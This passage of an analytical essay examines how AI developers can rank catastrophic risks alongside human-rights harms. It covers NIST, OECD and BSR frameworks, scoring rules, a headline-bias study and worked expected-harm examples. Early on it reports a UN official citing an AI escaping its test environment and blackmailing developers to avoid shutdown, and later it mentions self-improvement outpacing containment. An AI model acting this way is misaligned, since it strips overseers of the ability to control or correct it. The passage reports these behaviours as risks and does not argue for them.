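Much also depends on which threats count as reasonably foreseeable. A developer that has published how its model could help someone make a weapon can hardly claim later that the threat was unforeseeable. Loss of human control over AI is more contested, but senior human rights officials now take it seriously. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He gave two examples of AI that is too powerful: a system that escapes its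 testing environment, and one that blackmails developers to avoid being switched off (Türk, 2026, in *HRC 63*).

In his speech, Türk called for agreed red lines and independent verification, and then for attention to AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. His office produced the B-Tech taxonomy, and the speech shows that he regards both kinds of harm as human rights concerns, though he did not explain how a company should rank them.

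### An early attempt to join the two approaches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, in January 2023. While NIST was still drafting it, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, offered more detailed advice on the largest risks in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). They covered catastrophes and human rights in one document, reasoning that protecting rights is part of preventing catastrophe and that catastrophes often do most harm to people who are already disadvantaged.

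Both parts follow the structure of the NIST framework, which divides risk management into four functions: "map" for identifying risks, "measure" for rating a system's trustworthiness, "manage" for deciding what to do about risks, and "govern" for policies and responsibilities. In the part on catastrophes, an organisation looks for harms to individuals, groups and society. It must not limit itself to the most likely scenarios or drop a scenario because it cannot yet measure its probability. It then rates each harm on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high".

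The human rights part begins with due diligence as early as possible in a system's life. The organisation works through articles of the Universal Declaration, asking, for example, how the system's decisions could affect the right to life or how someone could use the system for surveillance. It then acts on the harms it finds, checks whether its measures work, gives victims a way to complain, and reports on the most severe risks.

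The two parts do not combine into a single ranking. The guidance on human rights has no severity scale, and the scale in the guidance on catastrophes is too coarse to substitute for one. An event that kills one person and an event with a catastrophic effect on a whole country can both be rated "high". Major financial loss to the organisation also rates as "high" on this scale, which Barrett and colleagues adapted from NIST's guidance on information security. A company could therefore give the same rating to a large loss of its own money and to a person's death. The UN Guiding Principles try to prevent this confusion between risk to the business and risk to people.

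The document was more successful as a plan for later work. It proposed a separate profile, or set of supplementary guidance, for general-purpose models, so that developers could assess underlying risks without knowing every final product. Researchers at Berkeley, including Barrett, published such a profile in November 2023 and have since revised it. NIST issued its own profile for generative AI in July 2024. It lists twelve risks, including chemical and biological weapons, privacy, harmful bias and abusive sexual content. Official guidance now had a single list, but NIST ordered it alphabetically, so developers still had to decide which risks came first.

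### What the OECD asks of model developers

The OECD's guidance for responsible AI goes further in one respect by building on a procedure that already ranks harms by severity and likelihood. It covers suppliers of data and other inputs, companies involved in developing and operating AI systems (including model developers), and companies that use them. The guidance also matches its step on identifying risks to the article of the EU's AI Act that sets duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

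The procedure has six steps. In the first, a company adopts policies on responsible conduct and gives senior managers and the board responsibility for them. The OECD's suggestions for this step include setting risk-tolerance thresholds, which help the company classify the severity and likelihood of a risk as low, medium or high and can trigger a particular response or a closer investigation.

The second step is to find and assess possible harms. A developer keeps a register of its AI systems and gathers information from sources such as incident databases, court cases, trade unions and affected communities. If it cannot examine every system in depth, it can screen each new one with a short questionnaire and investigate those that show signs of high risk. The OECD's examples of high-risk uses, drawn from several existing frameworks, begin with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear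 risks. A developer that followed the guidance would therefore consider catastrophic risks in the same assessment as other risks.

It then ranks what it has found. The other four steps, from reducing the harms to providing a remedy, complete the usual cycle of human rights due diligence, which can include a threshold on dangerous capabilities.

The OECD's thresholds classify risks but, unlike capability thresholds, do not commit a developer to specific safeguards. A company could connect the two by deciding that any risk of high severity requires a capability test before release, even if its likelihood is low. The OECD leaves that decision to the company. Its guidance includes risk-tolerance thresholds as one of seven practical examples for company policies, with a warning that not every example will suit every company. It also does not specify where "high" begins, so two developers could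 both follow it and set very different cutoffs.

### Anthropic's wider framework for harms

Anthropic describes its approach to harms outside its Responsible Scaling Policy in *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (Anthropic, 2025), which covers problems from biological threats to child safety, disinformation and fraud. It sorts harms into five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic and societal harms, and effects on individual autonomy. Within each, the company considers likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution, and how feasible it is to reduce the harm.

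Some of these factors closely resemble the UN ones. Likelihood means the same thing in both, and scale and affected populations together cover much of what "scope" means in the UN texts. Duration is related to remediability, since a harm that nobody can repair will last, but they are not identical. A short leak of someone's medical records may be impossible to undo, while a wrongful denial of benefits can last for years and still be mostly repaired with back payments.

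Gravity has no clear equivalent among the dimensions, which cover the kind of harm but not how serious it is for the person who suffers it. Causality and the technology's contribution help establish how far Anthropic is responsible, which the UN Guiding Principles treat separately from severity. The feasibility of reducing a harm helps in choosing what to do, but a salience ranking should not place a harm lower because it is difficult to prevent.

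The framework is therefore fairly close in breadth to a salience assessment, though it does not start from internationally recognised rights or explicitly put severity before likelihood. Anthropic also presents it as a complement to the scaling policy, which still covers catastrophic risks. The framework shows which factors the company considers, but not how it weighs them or whether it thinks fraud is more urgent than, say, emotional dependence on chatbots.

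### Whether smaller harms can build up into a catastrophe

Two separate lists would be especially misleading if the harms on one could lead to those on the other. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that they could in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Kasirzadeh calls the usual account "decisive" because it involves a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. She contrasts it with an "accumulative" account, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it can no longer absorb a shock.

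Her scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. A healthy society could survive the damage from any one of these, but they make one another worse. For example, people who have seen too many fakes stop believing accurate news, and governments that face unrest watch their citizens more closely. A trigger such as a major cyberattack on power grids then causes a collapse that it would not have caused years earlier.

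Barrett and colleagues list similar mechanisms in their guidance, including small harms that add up over time and risks that are unlikely in any one year but become likely over a longer period. An accident with a 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. They also list harms that appear only when many copies of a system make the same decision, and harms that occur only when another problem is already present. They include the same bias across a large part of the population as a possible cause of severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

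The accumulative account is a hypothesis, and the scenario illustrates it without showing how likely it is. The main uncertainty is whether damage would build up faster than societies repair it. Banks improve their checks after a wave of scams, courts and legislatures respond to abuses, and people can get better at spotting fakes. A collapse would require these repairs to fail in several places at once. The account is also hard to use for setting priorities, because almost any harm could weaken society somewhat.

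Even so, it shows a weakness in ranking each risk separately. Disinformation might rank in the middle of a developer's list, but if it leads people to ignore health advice during an epidemic, it also makes the top entry worse. The OECD asks companies to consider such links when deciding which risks to address first. A developer can do this by noting beside each harm which others it would make more likely or more severe, without having to believe that civilisation will collapse. But it should not value rights only for their contribution to stability, because a woman whose colleagues circulate fake nude pictures of her is seriously harmed even if society is no closer to collapse.

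### The call for a moratorium on frontier AI

Human rights organisations have begun to use both arguments in public. On 29 September 2026, some of them called for an immediate global moratorium on the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports more than 60 signatories. They included Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, and other members of IFEX, an international network that defends free expression. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which the signatories say they work on digital and labour rights, corporate accountability, gender and racial justice, education, the environment and civil liberties.

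The statement appeals to both catastrophic risk and human rights, but gives more space to harms that have already occurred. One sentence refers to experts' warnings of an existential threat, and the next lists mass fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of power and wealth. The statement also defines frontier AI by its potential for "severe or widespread harm to humans", so a model could qualify if the harm it might cause is either grave or broad in scope.

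The conditions for lifting the moratorium combine the two approaches more thoroughly. Independent assessors would have to check advanced models against safety and human rights standards before release, and certification would require effective ways to contain a model and shut it down. Companies would have to conduct human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for the companies and their executives. Governments would have to ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as self-improvement that outpaces attempts to contain it.

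The statement is good evidence that people who work on rights can support measures against catastrophe without giving up their other concerns. It is much weaker evidence that a single ranking works, because a moratorium would stop all frontier development without anyone having to decide which risk to address first.

The wider field is also less united than the statement might suggest. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four other open letters on AI governance from July to October 2026. One, from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to help gain time to address emerging risks. Another, on human rights, had 84 signatories, mostly academics, civil society organisations and technical experts from the global majority (roughly, the countries outside Europe and North America). The other two were about independent evaluation of AI.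 All four supported independent oversight, but few people had signed more than one, and the organisers had worked separately. Pielemeier, whose organisation helps to lead the project behind the human rights letter, saw a critical lack of coordination. A developer that wanted a joint assessment would have to bring together people who seldom work with each other and may disagree about what matters most.

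### Whether one kind of harm would crowd out the other

Critics on both sides fear that their concerns would lose out in a merged ranking. If severity decides the order, an engineered epidemic will always come before biased hiring, however many people lose jobs to the bias. A company that worked strictly from the top might put all its resources into preventing catastrophes and never address the harms its products are already causing. The EU's Code of Practice shows a similar tendency, since it covers both kinds of risk but requires a full assessment in every case only for the four dangers it specifies.

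The opposite could happen inside a company. Managers who review one long list of risks every month might keep postponing work on a possible catastrophe, because it has not produced the complaints, lawsuits and newspaper stories that existing harms do. A separate policy with a fixed threshold protects that work from the pressure of more immediate business.

A salience ranking was never meant to be applied so strictly, since the company remains accountable for every harm on the list. The two kinds of work also call for different people. A virologist who tests a model for dangerous knowledge would probably not otherwise be improving its answers in Palestinian Arabic. But both kinds of work need computing power and the attention of senior managers, and both may require delaying a release.

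A developer could therefore set a minimum budget and staff for each kind of risk and use the ranking to allocate the rest. It could also keep its capability thresholds as fixed limits within the joint assessment, so that progress on bias could not offset a dangerous result. Reserving resources this way concedes something to the critics, because severity alone would no longer determine the company's priorities. The joint assessment would still provide a shared list of risks, common terms for describing harm, and a place to settle conflicts between safeguards and rights.

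### Whether rights can account for people not yet born

Another objection is philosophical. Human rights belong to individual people, and companies are supposed to find out how they affect those people, by talking to them if possible. But extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Some people think this would be the worst part of the loss, and in their view a ranking of harms to living people leaves out most of what is at stake.

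Even if future generations counted for nothing, no other harm could rank above human extinction. It would kill everyone alive, more than eight billion people, and leave nobody to provide a remedy.

Human rights law also gives some consideration to future people. The UN Human Rights Committee counts environmental damage and climate change among the gravest dangers to the right to life, for people alive today and for later generations. But that passage most naturally refers to people who will exist and have to live on a damaged planet. A company could apply the same reasoning to a model that helped someone release a persistent disease, since children born decades later might catch it. The company could not consult those children, but the UN Guiding Principles already allow companies to consult experts and advocates when they cannot reach the people concerned.

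It is much harder to say that someone who will never be born has lost a right. Suppose an engineered virus made everyone infertile but did no other damage. The people alive would suffer grave harm, including the loss of any chance to have children, so the virus would rank very high. But the ranking would not count the billions of lives that would never begin. Some people will see this as a serious omission, while others will think nobody has been wronged by never being born.

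A developer can put extinction first on its list without settling that disagreement. The disagreement would matter if the developer had to decide how much harm to people now alive it could accept in return for a slightly smaller chance of extinction.

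## Whether severity and likelihood can be estimated before the uses are known

To make that choice, or any other between two risks, a developer needs at least a rough idea of how severe and how likely each one is. BSR tried to judge this for generative AI as a whole and had trouble with all four factors. It expected scope to be very large in almost every case. Gravity and remediability varied so much with the situation that BSR considered them only at a high level, and it thought an analysis of likelihood would be less informative for a whole industry than for a single product. Assessing one model is easier than assessing all of generative AI, but the developer of a general-purpose model still faces the same problems.

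### What open-ended use does to each factor

Scope, the number of people a harm could reach, looks like the easiest factor to estimate. BSR suggests inferring it from current usage, but this gives the same baseline for every risk, so the baseline cannot help a developer rank them. If a model has 500 million users, all of them could receive a wrong answer, a biased answer or somebody else's personal data.

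The number of users is a poor measure of scope, though. For many harms it is only an upper limit, and sexual deepfakes can harm more people than that because the people depicted need not be users. A developer can get a better measure by estimating how many people each harm would reach. Suppose 2% of the 500 million users ask about medicines and one in 1,000 of them gets a wrong dose, which is about 10,000 people. If the model also gives worse answers in a language that 40 million of its users speak, that harm reaches 4,000 times as many people.

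Another useful measure is the share of a particular group that a harm reaches, which the Council of Europe's non-binding *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) calls the group's level of exposure. It gives the example of people on low incomes, who may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits.

Gravity varies more from case to case. According to BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide for companies' responsible AI staff, the severity of a harm from a general-purpose chatbot depends heavily on where it occurs, and mistakes in health care or criminal justice can be especially serious. The estimate also depends on how many outputs the developer considers together. An image generator that reproduces a harmful gender stereotype once does little damage, but BSR warns that doing so consistently could eventually contribute to a rise in gender-based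 violence.

Remediability depends on what happens after the model produces its output. A newspaper editor who notices an error in a draft can correct it before publication, but someone who reads the same error in a chat window may act on it straight away. Recovery is also harder for some people, for example because of their age or social position. Before release, a developer can be confident about remediability mainly for harms that are irreversible in any setting, such as death.

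Likelihood can mean whether a harm will ever happen or how often it will happen. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million. The chance of at least one such answer is about 63% after a million conversations and more than 99.99% after ten million. Nearly every known harm will therefore happen at least once with a popular model, so asking whether a harm will ever happen doesn't distinguish the risks, just as scope didn't. BSR considers it certain that people will try to misuse generative AI. A developer learns more by asking how often a harm will happen, which BSR's guide also allows. That works for common errors but not for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

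### Dividing a risk into scenarios

One way to supply missing context is to analyse risk scenarios. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for sorting systems by their intended use, which leaves little room to adjust when circumstances change. It proposes instead analysing scenarios in which several factors interact. In one example, a court uses software to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. The likelihood of harm depends on factors that increase the risk and preventive measures that reduce it. After estimating likelihood and severity, the assessor still has to weigh the rights and interests at stake and decide whether the system is suitable.

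A model's developer could do something similar with wrong answers about medicines. A pharmacology student who gets a wrong dose from the model may lose a mark on a test. An adult with a cold will probably check the packet. A parent with no doctor nearby might give a baby ten times the right amount and kill the child. Wrong medical information varies too much in severity for a single rating, but the developer can rate each of these cases and put the third near the top of its list before it knows who will build a health app on the model.

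Developers can also use scenarios to find which rankings depend on how a model is used. If the mildest plausible case of one harm is worse than the worst plausible case of another, the first harm ranks higher whatever the use. If the ranges overlap, as they probably do for medical errors and voice-cloning scams, the developer needs more information to rank them.

This method takes a lot of work, because ten uses, eight groups of users and six kinds of failure make 480 combinations. A developer would have to screen them quickly and examine only the worst in detail. The developer also has to think of the scenarios, and will miss some uses that its customers later invent. Interviews with people in the relevant jobs or communities can fill some of these gaps.

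### What use data and incident records add

A developer that has released a model before may have records of how many users asked about medicines, which languages they wrote in and how often they wanted help with a legal document. The developer can use these to estimate scope more accurately and see which scenarios are common.

Conversation records are much less useful for judging gravity, because they usually end when the conversation does. The developer may see a tenant's draft letter to a landlord but not whether the tenant was evicted. If people use the model through another company's app, the developer may not know who they are. It gets no records from people who run an open model on their own computers. Reading conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, so a developer has to decide how closely to look. A more capable model may also attract uses that do not appear in the old records.

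Incident records, such as court cases, complaints and news reports, document harm that people have already suffered. They can show how serious the harm was and whether the victim got a remedy. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal's award showed that money can repair this kind of harm. A single death after a chatbot's advice would show that the gravest outcome is possible, even if nobody can say how often to expect it.

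Counting complaints is a poor way to rank harms, because people report some harms far more readily than others. Suppose a developer receives 50 complaints about scams and five about biased hiring. If one scam victim in ten complains, there were about 500 victims. If only one in 1,000 applicants rejected because of bias suspects the software and complains, there were about 5,000, ten times as many. A developer can partly correct for this by testing for harms that victims are unlikely to notice.

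BSR recommends using relevant quantitative data without letting it constrain the assessor's professional judgement. It describes human rights assessment as more of an art than a science and accepts that the probability of a risk can be impossible to calculate. This advice is sensible, but relying on judgement makes a company's ranking harder for outsiders to challenge. A developer can help outsiders by publishing the figures it had and explaining where its ranking departed from them.

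### Five-level scales

Assessors often turn such judgements into grades. BSR used the scales below to assess Lantern, a programme in which technology companies exchange warnings about accounts and activity linked to child sexual exploitation.

| Level | Scope | Gravity | Remediability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The smallest range of users or other people | Unlikely to cause bodily harm, psychological damage or a change in living standards | A remedy will restore people to their earlier position | Highly unlikely |
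| 2 | A limited range | Could cause indirect bodily harm, psychological damage or a moderate change in living standards | A remedy is likely to restore them | Some minor risk |
| 3 | A majority | Likely to cause direct bodily harm, lasting psychological damage or a major change in living standards | A remedy may help to restore them | More probable than not |
| 4 | A larger majority | May cause death, irreversible loss of physical or mental capacities, or significant disruption to living standards | A remedy can rarely restore them | Highly likely |
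| 5 | A significant population or everyone | Certain to cause harm of the kind in level 4 | A remedy will not restore them | Already happening or certain to happen |

The scales make an assessor consider each factor separately and give colleagues something specific to dispute. They suited Lantern, which had a defined purpose, but some of the grades are hard to interpret for a general-purpose model.

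The scope scale, for example, measures the share of relevant people affected, whereas the UN definition concerns the number. A harm that reaches 1% of a model's 500 million users would probably get the lowest grade, although it affects five million people. The gravity scale also includes some likelihood, since levels 4 and 5 differ only in how certain the damage is. An assessor who then grades likelihood separately counts it twice. In BSR's more general version of the scales, the top gravity grade is for irreversible harm, so gravity overlaps with remediability instead.

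The top grade for likelihood covers anything that is already happening, so a harm might receive it after one documented case. Most familiar chatbot risks would qualify. The general version adds percentages, but its lowest band covers 0 to 10%, so a 9% chance and a one-in-a-million chance get the same grade. BSR adapts the scales to each assessment, and a developer could add finer bands or use rates. BSR calls the Lantern criteria directional and says they rely on professional judgement.

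Engineers have also drawn up scales for general models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. The scale in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) has four levels of severity, which an assessor combines with a grade for frequency. It mixes gravity with scope, so a consequential error that affects many people gets a higher grade than one that affects a few. It also puts a significant loss of assets in the same top category as death, which a ranking based on human rights should not do. Its template for recording risks is more useful. One entry concerns a system whose training data makes it more likely to miss skin cancer in patients of some races. Even a scale for general models is easiest to apply once the assessor has a particular use in mind.

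### A scoring rule and what the Council of Europe adopted

A company can go further and combine the grades into one number. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a rule of this kind to the Council of Europe in September 2021. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, add three scores for each possible harm:

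- **Gravity:** from 1 for moderate or minor harm to 4 for catastrophic harm, assuming the worst case.
- **People affected:** 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than a million.
- **Likelihood:** from 1 for unlikely to 4 for very likely.

A total of 5 or less is a low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. In one example, a system that affects between 10,001 and 100,000 people might deprive someone of life or physical integrity. This harm scores 4 for gravity, 1 for the number of people affected and 2 for likelihood. The total is 7, a high risk. Discrimination by the same system scores 3, 1 and 2, for a total of 6, a moderate risk.

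The score for people affected would not help rank the risks of a popular general-purpose model. It comes from one question about the whole system, so it adds the same number to every harm's total and leaves their order unchanged, whatever the system's size. Any system that affects more than a million people also gets the same score of 2, whether it affects two million or two billion. The score does help in comparing systems, because the same harm can move from a low to a moderate risk when a system reaches more people.

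The order therefore depends equally on gravity and likelihood. Suppose a developer thinks its model is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon that could kill thousands, but very likely to spread false information. The weapon risk scores 7 (4 + 2 + 1). False information could score 8 (2 + 2 + 4), because the rule treats harm to the information environment as serious but not critical. False information would then rank above the weapon, contrary to the UN principle that severity comes first.

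Leslie and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They meant the rule only for a preliminary analysis, to decide how much further work and consultation a project needs. For both of these scores, they would recommend full diligence and extensive consultation. Their later, more detailed assessment puts severity first and treats likelihood as at most a secondary concern. They also leave remediability until then, when the people affected can take part. The rule is a reasonable way to decide which projects need a closer look, but a developer should not use it for the final ranking of a model's risks.

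The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted its own methodology in November 2024, which kept the four factors but not the scoring rule. The authorities or the project team can choose to combine the factors with a formula, a matrix or a qualitative procedure. Their method can account for both grave effects on a few people and milder effects on many. This flexibility avoids giving rough guesses false precision, but two developers with similar models could follow the guidance and produce different rankings.

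### A test of five models on one task

Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) took a more experimental approach in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*. They chose one use of language models, decided which outputs would threaten people's rights, and counted how often the models produced them.

The use was writing headlines for political news, a task some newsrooms already gave to language models. Many people read only the headline, so a misleading one can do damage even if the article is accurate. The researchers selected 14 articles about Donald Trump's false claim, in the US presidential debate of September 2024, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Each article came from a different news organisation, and these included national and international outlets from across the political spectrum, three local papers in Ohio, and The Haitian Times, which serves the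 Haitian diaspora.

Raman and colleagues wrote 12 versions of the instruction. Some asked for Associated Press style, some for a headline that summarised the article, and some for a headline that was "clear, unbiased" or "factual, informative". They gave all 168 combinations of article and instruction to each of Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. All five models are now old, so the results are more useful as a trial of the method than as a guide to current products.

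The researchers focused on two rights: access to information and freedom of thought. For access to information, they turned the factors into measures as follows:

- **Gravity** depended on how the headline treated the false claim. An explicit correction was the least harmful, an implicit one came next, and no correction was the worst.
- **Likelihood** was the share of a model's headlines in each of those three groups.
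- **Scope** was the share of uncorrected headlines that mentioned Haitians, immigrants or migrants, because such headlines could do extra harm to those groups.

They did not measure remediability, because it depends on what the organisation using the model can do after the harm occurs, and the headline contains no information about that. They considered it afterwards and judged that remedies would be limited, since people who see a headline on social media may never see the correction.

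Across all five models, 53.3% of the headlines explicitly corrected the claim, 28.2% did so implicitly and 18.5% did not correct it. Claude explicitly corrected it in 65.8% of its headlines and failed to correct it in 13.8%, compared with 48.2% and 24.8% for Llama. Both models received the same articles and instructions, so a newsroom using Llama instead of Claude would have had to catch about 1.8 times as many uncorrected headlines.

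For freedom of thought, Raman and colleagues compared the political slant of each headline with that of the original. They placed both on a left-right scale by converting the text into numbers that represent its meaning. The models significantly strengthened the original slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in only 0.2%. They also mentioned ethnicity much more often than the original headlines did.

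The last step, from these percentages to a judgement about rights, is less convincing. The researchers rated the likelihood of harm as medium for access to information, where 18.5% of headlines lacked a correction, and as high for freedom of thought, where changes of slant were much rarer. The frequent mentions of ethnicity may explain the higher rating, but the study sets no cutoff for "medium" or "high", so another team could rate the two risks the other way round from the same measurements.

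### Whether Claude's failures were worse

Raman and colleagues found that 72.8% of Claude's uncorrected headlines named the ethnic group, the highest share of any model. They concluded that Claude made the harm less likely and less grave but tended to increase its scope. However, uncorrected headlines were a relatively small share of Claude's total. Multiplying that share by 72.8% shows that about 10% of all its headlines both left the claim uncorrected and named the group. The table gives the same calculation for the other models, using the figures in the study's appendix.

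| Model | Headlines with no correction | Share of those that named the ethnic group | Share of all headlines that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.8% | 69.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.3% | 62.9% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.7% | 71.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 51.9% | 6.6% |

Claude has the worst figure in the third column but the second best in the last, behind GPT-4o. A newsroom that used each model for 1,000 headlines like these would have got about 100 of the more harmful kind from Claude and 171 from Llama. So the study does not show that Claude exposed Haitians to more harm overall. Claude's developer can still use the 72.8% to see what the model's remaining failures were like and what to work on next.

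Small differences in the table, such as the one-point gap between Claude and GPT-4o in the share of headlines with no correction, may not mean much. The researchers labelled 120 of the models' headlines by hand and used keywords to label the full set, but the keyword labels matched the human ones only about 79% of the time. The uncorrected headlines also varied in how harmful they were. One example repeats the claim that Haitian migrants are eating pets, while another says only that a mayor is managing a growing Haitian population.

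### From one task to a whole model

A developer cannot take the 18.5% as the general rate at which these models spread false information. Raman and colleagues tested one task, in English, on stories about one claim that moderators had already corrected during the debate. They accept that their measures would need substantial changes for medicine, law or education. They don't consider this a defect, because the UN Guiding Principles concern a company's own products and a company can act on a result that applies to only one of them. This reasoning works better for a newspaper than for a developer whose model thousands of companies will use.

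The developer could repeat the method for selected tasks that are common or could do grave harm. It would then have to multiply each failure rate by how often people use the model for that task. For example, a model that fails in 10% of a million legal summaries produces 100,000 bad summaries. If it fails in 0.1% of a billion everyday questions, it produces a million bad answers. The summaries may still deserve more attention if each failure does more damage, which the developer would have to judge for itself.

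Even then, a bad output can cause harm only if somebody asks for it and somebody then publishes it, believes it or acts on it. Suppose newsrooms request 10,000 headlines of this kind and 1,850 lack a correction. If editors catch 90% of the failures, they will publish 185. If they catch only half, they will publish 925, five times as many. In the study, the worst model failed to correct the claim only about twice as often as the best one. Editing quality could therefore matter more than the choice of model, and the developer knows very little about the editing before release.

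A tendency that appears in very different tasks probably does carry over to new ones. If a model drops corrections from headlines, medical summaries and children's homework, the developer has good reason to expect the same in products it has not tested. If the problem appears only in headlines, a warning to news organisations may be enough. Testing a few dissimilar tasks is therefore more informative than testing many similar ones.

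### The same gap in capability tests

Tests for catastrophic capabilities have a similar limitation. A test of biological knowledge can show how much a model could help someone who asked, but the developer still has to estimate how many people will ask, whether they will get past the safeguards, and whether they could make and release a biological weapon.

Data on use can fill in some of the missing steps for everyday harms, because the same things happen many times. A developer can count requests for headlines and ask editors how many errors they catch. Data on use helps less with biological weapons, because the people who want to build them are rare, hide what they are doing, and change their methods when a filter stops them. A developer could infer little about the next year from a year without an attack, especially if it had just released a more capable model.

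Severity is easier to judge in the catastrophic case, because an engineered epidemic would be extremely severe whichever company deployed the model. The developer is mainly uncertain about its likelihood. With misleading headlines, the developer can count the failures but may not know how much harm each one does.

Capability thresholds avoid part of this difficulty because a developer can apply them without estimating the probability of an attack. This is consistent with giving severity priority over likelihood. Capability tests can still mislead the developer, since a model that answers expert questions well may be less help to a novice in a laboratory than its test results suggest.

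Trials that compare people working with and without a model come closer to measuring real harm than tests of the model alone, because they measure what people actually do with its help. Developers already run such trials for dangerous capabilities and could run them for rights risks too. In the headline case, they could give two groups of editors the same articles and deadline, let only one group use the model, and count the uncorrected claims each group was ready to publish.

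## How a small chance of catastrophe weighs against frequent serious harm

Even a developer with good estimates of each harm's severity and likelihood needs a rule for combining the two. It could multiply severity by likelihood to get the expected harm (the average over many repetitions). It could rank harms first by severity and then by likelihood, as in a salience ranking. Or it could set a level of harm in advance and act only on risks that could reach it, which is roughly how capability thresholds work.

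### One invented example under three rules

In this invented example, a developer's model carries two risks. In Harm A, the model's mistakes are nearly certain to gravely injure 2,000 people every year, each in a separate incident. Harm B has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would kill 10,000 people at once. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die.

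To compare the expected harms, the developer has to decide how many grave injuries are as bad as one death. The two harms tie if it chooses 20. If it chooses ten, the 100 expected deaths from harm B count as 1,000 injuries, half as much as harm A, so A comes first. If it chooses 50, they count as 5,000 injuries and B comes first.

Ranking by severity puts B first. Death is more serious than injury, 10,000 people is more than 2,000, and death can't be remedied, whereas some of the injured will recover. The 1% chance would matter only if the two harms were about equally severe.

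For the third rule, suppose the developer acts only on harms that could kill or gravely injure at least 1,000 people in a single incident. Only B qualifies. The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Version of the example | Expected harm | Severity first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, with a death counted as 10 injuries | A first | B first | B only |
| A death counts as 50 injuries | B first | B first | B only |
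| A death counts as 10 injuries, but B has a 3% chance | B first | B first | B only |
| A death counts as 50 injuries, but B has a 0.1% chance | A first | B first | B only |
| A death counts as 10 injuries, and B would kill 900 people | A first | Debatable, since B is graver but A affects more people | Neither |

In the first four rows, A has the greater expected harm when the yearly probability of B, multiplied by the weight of a death, is less than 0.2. That means a probability below 2% if the weight is 10, and below 0.2% if the weight is 100.

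Neither number affects the severity ranking, as long as death counts as graver than injury. But the ranking can depend on the period over which the developer counts victims. Over ten years, harm A would injure 20,000 people, twice as many as harm B could kill in one disaster. B would still be graver, but A would have the wider scope, and the UN Guiding Principles have no formula for weighing gravity against scope.

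### What each rule gets right

Someone who dies alone loses as much as someone who dies in a crowd, and expected harm counts their deaths equally. If its estimates were right, a developer that ranked risks by expected harm over many decisions would tend to prevent the most harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international risk management standard ISO 31000 for the advice to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocate effort in proportion. If a death counts as ten injuries, two-thirds of the effort would go to A and one-third to B. But if a cheap safeguard would nearly eliminate B, the developer should buy it first, whatever the proportions.

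A severity ranking depends much less on probabilities, which are often guesses. The company usually makes these guesses itself and can save money by guessing low. But a strict severity ranking is harder to defend if harm A kills its 2,000 victims each year instead of injuring them. The ranking would still put B first, because 10,000 deaths are worse than 2,000, even though A would kill 20,000 people in ten years and there is about a 90% chance that B would not happen in that time.

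The UN approach has two partial answers. A developer could treat both harms as similar in severity, since both involve mass death, and rank them by likelihood. The developer also cannot ignore A while it works on B, since it owes a remedy for harm it has already caused or contributed to. These answers make the ranking more sensible, but only by giving likelihood and present harm more influence than "severity first" suggests.

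A threshold is the easiest of the three to check. Once a company publishes a figure, outsiders can see whether a scenario exceeds it without agreeing on the scenario's probability or on how many injuries equal a death. But a threshold gives the developer no guidance on risks below it or on how to rank those above it.

### The UN guide's reasoning on low probability

In its answers on Principle 24, the United Nations guide explains why a low probability alone cannot lower a severe harm's priority. Under the guide, a key factor in whether a company may legitimately delay work on a harm is whether the harm can be remedied.

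A company that delays acting on a risk is taking the chance that harm will occur in the meantime. If the company can fully repair the damage, the people affected may end up no worse off, but if the damage is permanent, they bear all of it, however unlikely it was. A checklist in the guide therefore tells companies to treat a severe potential harm as a priority "regardless of its probability".

This argument supports B less than it may seem to. If the developer puts off work on A for a year, some of the 2,000 victims will lose a limb or their sight, which no remedy will restore. Delaying work on either A or B risks permanent damage, but for A that damage is almost certain. The guide gives the developer a good reason not to dismiss B for its 1% chance, but no reason to make A's victims wait.

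### Adding up separate harms

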